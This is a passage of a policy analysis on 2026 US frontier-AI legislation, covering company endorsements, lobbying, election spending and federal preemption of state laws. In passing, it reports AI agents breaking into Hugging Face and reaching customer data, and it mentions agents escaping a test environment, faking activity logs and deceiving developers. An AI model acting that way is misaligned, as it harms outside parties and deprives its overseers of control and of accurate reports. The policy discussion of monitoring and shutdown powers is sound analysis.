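| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Audits kept, but delayed until 2028 | Yearly independent audits |
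| Amendments to SB 53 | OpenAI, 21 August 2026 | Ten days before the legislature's deadline | Monitoring and stronger security during development |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Last month of the session | None directly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI, 9 September 2026 | Day of signing | None directly |
| California's November proposals | Anthropic, in part, November 2026 | Recommendations only | State standards, testing and a shutdown power |

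### Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last large round of cuts to the bill. The softening suited Anthropic, which praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said that its requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many rivals already followed. Nobody has said publicly who asked for each cut, so Anthropic's part in them, if any, is unknown.

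The endorsement still carried some political risk. The legislature had not yet held its final vote. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, as giving SB 53 about a 75 percent chance of being signed. Much of the industry opposed the bill. The Consumer Technology Association said that SB 53 and similar bills would drive investment and jobs elsewhere, according to NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*.

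The yearly audit in Illinois is better evidence that Anthropic did not mean to stop at disclosure, because it went beyond existing practice. However, the auditors will mostly check whether companies keep their own promises.

Anthropic gave up much less by supporting SB 813 and AB 1405, because both put their main duties on auditors. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required little of frontier developers. According to a California State Senate committee analysis, it covered only audits that another state statute required, and no California statute required audits of frontier developers.

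Anthropic specifically welcomed independent evaluation, the part of California's November plan closest to its own practice. The company already gives a team from METR "employee-like access" to its systems. In the remarks CalMatters quoted, Anthropic took no position on the plan's more demanding parts, which include a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund the state's public computing cluster.

### OpenAI

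OpenAI's position moved further than Anthropic's, and usually later. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to align California with national standards and warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53* pointed out that the letter did not name SB 53. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it withheld its support until Newsom had signed.

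By September 2026, OpenAI was describing this history more favorably. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, recalling how the company had acted while SB 53 was pending, had already called a similar claim "a little funny".

OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 315 is harder to dismiss. The company called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq, and on the day the House passed it, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the three states' requirements. Both happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so embarrassment over the attack cannot explain OpenAI's support.

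OpenAI's next move looked more like what the ceiling view predicts. In the 15 July post where he accepted audits and warned of policy creep, Lehane also told states to leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts. OpenAI had agreed to a higher standard than California's and was asking states to stay near that standard.

That position lasted less than two months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and on 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. By 9 September Lehane was writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills because its models' capabilities had recently jumped.

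OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to protect them better throughout development. These requirements would add to the existing law, which lets each company decide how to monitor its models. But OpenAI narrowly defined the incidents developers would watch for as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. In September the company also proposed requiring developers to give prompt written notice to "affected parties", meaning the organisations whose systems a model had entered.

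A duty written that way would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents reached customer data. It would not have covered agents that escaped their test environment but stayed inside OpenAI's own network, or agents that faked their activity logs without harming an outsider. It would also have required the company to notify the victim, but not necessarily the state. Newsom's September order was meant to cover a wider range of losses of control. OpenAI said it supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but was still working out which ones.

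The California endorsements are weaker evidence because of their timing. OpenAI proposed its amendments ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills, when there was little chance of adopting them. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. OpenAI endorsed the bill ten days later, on the day Newsom signed it, which was too late to help it through the legislature. OpenAI's support for independent audits in a pending Massachusetts bill is more useful evidence, because legislators there could still leave them out.

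OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules on the same day as its California endorsements. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to concern that AI could speed up its own development. The Next Web reported that Lehane wanted the national law to include a pause mechanism. That went beyond OpenAI's June plan, which would have let the federal testing centre recommend safeguards but not stop a release.

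Late that month, top AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company can accept a voluntary scheme while waiting for a law, but members of Congress who oppose a mandate can now cite the scheme as an alternative.

California published its plan on 18 November, two days after suing OpenAI. CalMatters' report on the plan quoted no response from the company.

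### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have said much less about these bills. Google opposed SB 1047, and Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" but had not endorsed it. After that, the clearest objections came from the trade association CCIA, which lobbies for Google and Meta. It asked Illinois's governor to veto SB 315 and, according to Broadband Breakfast, asked Connecticut's governor on 7 May to veto SB 5, but both governors signed the bills.

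A company can oppose a bill through a trade association without signing the letter itself. But an association's letter does not prove that every member agreed with it, and Google or Meta may have been indifferent to the Illinois audits. Their silence fits the ceiling view slightly better than support for the audits would have, but it is weak evidence.

AI companies also lobbied privately in Sacramento, reminding officials that other states wanted their investment and jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025). Campaigners said this pressure led to Newsom's 2025 veto of a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. The newspaper named Meta, Google and OpenAI among the companies that had grown closer to the Trump administration, but it attributed the threats to leave California to the industry as a whole.

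xAI went to court. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as did the federal Justice Department, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the act before any judge had ruled. The new version relies on giving people notice, and a privacy group complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Colorado law concerned discrimination by algorithms, so the case does not reveal what xAI thinks of frontier safety rules. It does show the company attacking a law with substantive mandates, after which the state retreated toward disclosure.

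### Leading the Future and its rivals

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, opposed even transparency laws. In September 2025 two of its executives warned that state AI bills might violate the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that gives Congress power over trade between states. A group it backed, the American Innovators Network, spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky.

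Its larger effort was Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces the idea to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who opposed the industry and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm, gave $12.5 million each that year, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million together.

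The group's first major target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. An ad in December 2025 described the act as "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Think Big, the group's Democratic arm, later spent more than $8 million against him. He lost his primary in June. The money was probably not the whole reason, since Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs, spent $15 million supporting him.

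This kind of spending can create a political ceiling even if a weak law does not contribute to it. A legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide not to sponsor an audit bill, whatever she thought of SB 53. To outside observers, her decision would look much like legislative fatigue.

Brockman helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI says it supported, while OpenAI was backing a stricter one in Illinois. The money came from him and his wife, not OpenAI, and he may simply disagree with his colleagues. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that he dropped plans to give another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had given to Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress, Mission Local found.

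Anthropic funded the other side, providing half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, Scripps News reports. Its allies in Congress include Wiener, whose plans to require testing and audits would also apply to Anthropic. A company hoping to keep the rules from going beyond disclosure would have little reason to help elect him.

Both networks could claim some success in the November elections. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, though NDTV Profit notes that many of them ran in safe seats. Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee together spent $4.8 million backing Senator Graham of South Carolina, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.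 Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would now fear those voters more than the industry's money.

However, the donors may not need many friendly members of Congress. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so 41 senators can block it. Few state legislatures have such a rule, which is one reason stricter laws have so far come from the states.

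Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent over $445 million by NDTV Profit's count, more than either network. About half went to Republicans in Texas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Neither account connects his spending to frontier safety laws, so it is poor evidence of xAI's position on them.

### Why companies supported stronger rules

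Anthropic and OpenAI may have meant what they said. They may have wanted rules that would burden their competitors more. Or they may have expected stricter rules and supported them to gain some influence.

Anthropic's political donations are the best evidence of sincerity on either side, because $40 million is a lot to spend on good publicity. For OpenAI, the best evidence is its support for audits in Illinois and Massachusetts, which the attack on Hugging Face alone doesn't explain in either state. OpenAI's explanation for changing its mind in September is also believable, because its agents had just broken into another business and it had learned something about the risks.

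OpenAI may have been acting in its own interest, because a law would make its competitors bear costs similar to those it had already paid. It said that stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that imposing such costs on competitors could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made much the same point in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

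How well a rule would shield a company from competitors depends on who has to comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new monitoring costs every large developer $25 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, one that had just passed the $500 million threshold would spend 5 percent, and a startup below the threshold would spend nothing. The rule would therefore hurt a company that was just becoming large but barely affect Google or Meta, OpenAI's richest competitors. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a company that trains more models has more to monitor, and OpenAI says the safeguards need a lot of computing.

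OpenAI also asked Congress to regulate only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and not to use safety rules against open models, which anyone can download and which compete with its paid products. A company trying to keep out competitors would more likely have asked for rules that covered many companies. Kimura's warning depended partly on the rules eventually reaching more companies, and he acknowledged that the protections might be needed anyway.

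A developer that sincerely wants to be careful also has reason to want its competitors bound. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow the race made this point about OpenAI's pause in training. The employee argued that only the leaders were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" If a sincere company would lose its lead by being careful alone, it would ask for a rule that burdens its rivals. A self-interested company would endorse many of the same rules, so those endorsements can't show which motive a company has.

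The suspicion that companies were accepting rules they couldn't avoid fits OpenAI's timing best. OpenAI supported SB 53 once it was law and SB 813 once the legislature had passed it. Lehane had said openly that the Democratic states would regulate anyway. California's attorney general was already investigating the company when he announced his endorsements in September, and the state sued in November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quoted the attorney general blaming the attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

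This explanation works less well for Anthropic, which backed SB 53 before the bill was certain to pass, and it does not explain why OpenAI supports audits in a Massachusetts bill that may never pass. If it is correct, OpenAI's support could also fade as the pressure does. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

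For the ceiling view, the limits of the companies' support matter more than the motive behind it. Both companies have backed state laws that require disclosure and outside checks on a developer's own promises. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but it wants national and international bodies to set them. Neither company has publicly backed giving a state the power to shut down a model, the strongest measure in California's November plan.

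## Preemption clauses and the federal bills of 2026

A higher level of government may bar legislators from requiring more than disclosure. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not order them to undergo safety audits. Illinois also reserved AI regulation to the state. New York City would have trouble requiring such audits even if the RAISE Act did not expressly forbid it, because New York courts strike down local laws that conflict with state law or regulate a field the state has taken over.

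SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York's office can also accept federal substitutes. But neither state can control what happens if Congress sets its own standard and forbids states to exceed it, as several federal proposals in 2026 would have done.

### Floor and ceiling preemption

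Floor preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one, while ceiling preemption also displaces stronger ones. If Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a floor would replace California's 15-day deadline, leave New York's and Illinois's deadlines unchanged, and let California adopt the 48-hour deadline that its November report recommends. A ceiling would set the deadline at 72 hours in every state. A federal ceiling of 15 days would displace the shorter deadline that the sponsors of New York's law fought to keep.

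A federal ceiling can still improve on the state laws in force when it passes, if Congress makes its requirements strict enough. The disadvantage comes later, when the ceiling prevents a state from adopting stricter rules. Its value therefore depends on what the federal law requires and how long it binds the states.

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered the states almost nothing in exchange. Its backers had already cut it from ten years to five, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The campaign for preemption began before SB 53 became law, so the transparency laws did not create the demand for it, though they gave the next set of bills a text to use.

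### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they credited the states with "serious work" but argued that AI risks cross state lines. The draft would have barred states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would have kept their general laws and their power over what happens after a company deploys a model.

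Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. Federal duties would have replaced the state ones, though state attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".

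The draft's text supported him. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found that it copied some of SB 53's transparency clauses almost word for word. Critics of state privacy laws had warned that Congress could turn a modest state model into a ceiling.

But the draft also went well beyond SB 53. It would have required large developers to hire federally licensed verification organizations to judge every six months whether they had complied and whether their precautions were adequate. Illinois's yearly audits mostly cover compliance. Developers would also have had to report incidents such as the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which no California agency can do. Bullock cited xAI as an example of why this was needed, saying it complies with SB 53 by describing its practices in cursory, general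 terms.

In other respects the draft was weaker than the state laws. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow three. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's list of incidents left out models that deceive their developers. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, whereas SB 53 covers safety employees who report a serious danger even if it breaks no law.

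Bullock, who works at the policy group LawAI, thought that replacing the three state laws with a strong federal equivalent would be a "very reasonable compromise". He doubted that courts would read the preemption clause so narrowly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law stopped states from doing. A court could similarly disregard how a state AI law is labeled and ask whether companies could comply only by changing how they train or test their models. On that reading, the clause might have preempted some child safety laws for chatbots.

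Bullock called the draft's federal framework the best yet proposed, but judged the draft as a whole "net-negative" because of its preemption clause. He worried most about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. His judgment seems right if states were likely to pass much stronger laws in those years, and California's November plan suggests that at least one state was.

The three-year limit made the bargain less one-sided than a permanent ceiling would have been. But Roll Call reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to license the verifiers, would also have lost its authority after three years. Without a new law, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal system lost its central agency. New York's new office would have had little to enforce in its first years, so it could hardly have developed the expertise that supporters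 of the floor view expect.

Hendrix lists two business groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. NetChoice backed the effort in general but wanted to change what its policy director called an "aggressive auditing regime". If the sponsors had agreed, the states would have given up the same powers for less in return.

Labour and consumer groups opposed preemption itself. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, said it was "not acceptable" to tie the states' hands, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue.

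### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the draft's broad phrase about AI development. Section 9 instead bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

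The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. The three-year limit that Doug Fiefia criticised at the December panel matches the June draft, not the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, but the word "new" in the clause is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 remains enforceable because it is a 2025 law and so imposes no new obligations. A company would reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal act, and would cite the sponsors' summary. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to the clause.

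Parts of the state laws would probably survive on either reading. Section 9 does not mention whistleblowers, so California and Illinois could keep protecting them. This matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Section 9 also preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies mainly on such laws, could continue.

The new federal duties would be stronger than the states' in most other respects:

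| Subject | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report theft of weights or loss of control that hurts nobody | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum standard for frameworks | Topics only | Commerce Department may set one | Commerce Department must set one |
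| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audits in Illinois from 2028 | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Yearly compliance audits; for the largest companies, adequacy at least every six months |
| Government power to stop a dangerous model | None | No clear power | Emergency orders |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | For reports of violations of federal law | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, per day | Same; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

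OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this bill, because a loss of control counts even if no one is hurt. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of their published documents, while SB 53 only requires them to keep these copies. State attorneys general could receive the incident reports and sue for penalties and court orders, though their cases would pause if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations. The power to seek court orders would give California's attorney general stronger means of enforcement than SB 53 does.

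The largest addition is the emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days and later ones up to 90 days each, and each renewal would require a new finding. No other federal official could use a different power to stop a model on that ground. Bullock explains that this limit might appeal to companies because on 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

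For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill also comes close to setting a level of safety. A licensed verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remains. This test could be lenient. A hypothetical model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass on simple arithmetic, because its expected loss is only $10 billion. However, the bill prescribes no formula, and a verifier could give the disaster more weight.

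The company would have to respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations. The bill itself would not require the company to follow them, but the Commerce Department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill's most serious weakness is that it protects more companies from state rules than it regulates. Federal duties begin at 10^26 computing operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. Section 9 protects every AI developer, however little computing it uses. The company in the earlier example that matched the world's best model with less computing would have no duties under the bill, and no state could pass a new law requiring it to publish a safety framework or report incidents. As models became more efficient,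 only Congress could extend these requirements to developers below the threshold.

The money thresholds would leave a similar gap. To count as a large frontier developer under the bill, a company needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI has the heavier duties under the state laws, but its three-year spending of $900 million would fall just short of the federal threshold. A startup that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over the same period would be covered federally but would not have the heavier state duties.

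### A floor instead

On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act in which section 9 becomes floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast reported that state laws more protective than the bill would survive, though she had not released the full text. Politico reported, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

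The revision answers the main objection to the July bill, but somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. That could be hard for a law like Illinois's. Its yearly audit would be weaker than a federal assessment every six months by a licensed verifier, but its whistleblower protections would be stronger if the federal bill had none. If courts compared whole laws, Illinois might lose its whistleblower protections because its audit is weaker. If they compared clause by clause, Illinois could keep those protections and lose the audit, but companies would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

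Some clauses would be hard to rank even on their own. A state might require developers to publish more of their test results than the federal law did. Its attorney general would call this more protective, but a company might argue that the details would help people misuse the model. Congress could reduce such disputes by naming the state laws it wanted to preserve, or by letting companies challenge a state rule only if they could not comply with both that rule and the federal law.

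The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and let the government stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 could therefore remain in force wherever they were stronger, and the federal rules would add an emergency power that none of them contains.

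Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill would leave room for her state to set its own safeguards. Her support shows that floor preemption has some support in both parties, which could matter in a Congress where neither party can pass a law alone. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text, so it is too early to compare its details with the FRONTIER Act's.

### The Senate's duty of care

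Senate negotiators were considering a draft with stricter duties and broader preemption, which Reuters described in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

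In substance, this is closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, than to SB 53. Neither California nor New York made due care a legal duty. A federal duty of care would let a court judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, even if the company had fully followed its own framework.

The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Without a text, nobody can tell whether the bill would override only the frontier laws or a much wider group. If it replaced the frontier laws with a strong duty of care and a working power to block releases, the public would probably be better protected at first, but the states could not respond if a later administration refused to use that power.

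### A state shutdown duty under each proposal

Suppose Congress passes one of these proposals and a state then adopts a new law in 2027. The state law would require large frontier developers to be able to shut down every frontier model they run, to have an outside body test the shutdown mechanism each year, and to tell the state whenever they use it in an emergency.

| Federal proposal | Shutdown mechanism | Yearly outside test | Report to the state |
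|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Barred before deployment; may survive afterwards | Same | Same |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Probably survives | Barred | Probably barred |
| Trahan's revision | Survives if more protective | Same | Same |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Survives if stronger than the federal rule | Same | Same |
| Senate draft | Probably barred | Probably barred | Probably barred |

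Under the June draft, the state could not tell a company when to stop a training run, since training is part of development. It would have a better case for regulating models already on the market. But OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, so the state might have been unable to apply its shutdown duty to the sort of model that had prompted that duty.

The FRONTIER Act would produce an odder result, because the state could require a shutdown mechanism but not an independent test of it. Section 9 does not clearly forbid requiring the mechanism, since that is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The ban on new auditing duties clearly covers the outside test. An emergency shutdown would also often be the kind of safety incident that only the federal government could require companies to report.

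A company might also challenge the mechanism itself, arguing that Congress had created a complete system for stopping dangerous models and that the state was interfering with it. The state could answer that the clause making emergency orders the exclusive route for federal officials does not mention state officials. This answer better supports a state requirement to install the mechanism than a state order to use it, because a state order could contradict a decision by the Secretary of Commerce to leave a model running.

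Trahan's revision should protect all three parts, but the company could still dispute whether they made people safer. If hospitals relied on a model, for example, the company could argue that shutting it down abruptly endangered patients. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have promised to let states adopt stronger protections. To keep that promise, the bill's final wording would have to prevent such arguments from defeating most state laws.

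### After the November elections

The elections changed which kind of preemption can pass the House. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, but she will no longer need Republican votes to pass it in the House. She had accepted ceiling preemption in June and July, when Republicans controlled the House. She revised the bill about two weeks after the election, which suggests that she had accepted the earlier clause partly to secure a Republican partner.

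A bill with floor preemption would still need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. It would then go to President Trump, whose administration has tried to restrict state AI laws. If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. Republicans can therefore still demand stronger preemption in return for supporting a federal law.

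Industry has reason to encourage preemption, since under a federal floor companies would still have to follow any stricter state rule. Matt Schruers of CCIA wants a harmonised approach, which a floor would deliver only if few states went beyond it. OpenAI wants "a consistent and repeatable approach at both the state and federal levels" for testing models. Its June plan would have preempted state laws on the same risks, but Trahan's revision would not. Even for the July bill, CCIA was not among the nine organisations that her office quoted in praise.

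The administration has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's former AI Act.

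Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws by executive order, and his group says the commission cannot eliminate them either. An order can start lawsuits and attach conditions to some grants, but a court would need a basis in the Constitution or a federal statute to strike down SB 53. White House pressure may still work without a ruling, as it may have in Utah.

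Meanwhile, states can keep legislating. Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six, and they won full control of six more state governments. If California adopts its November plan before Congress acts, a federal ceiling would have to cancel shutdown powers and safety standards already in force, not just prevent states from creating them.
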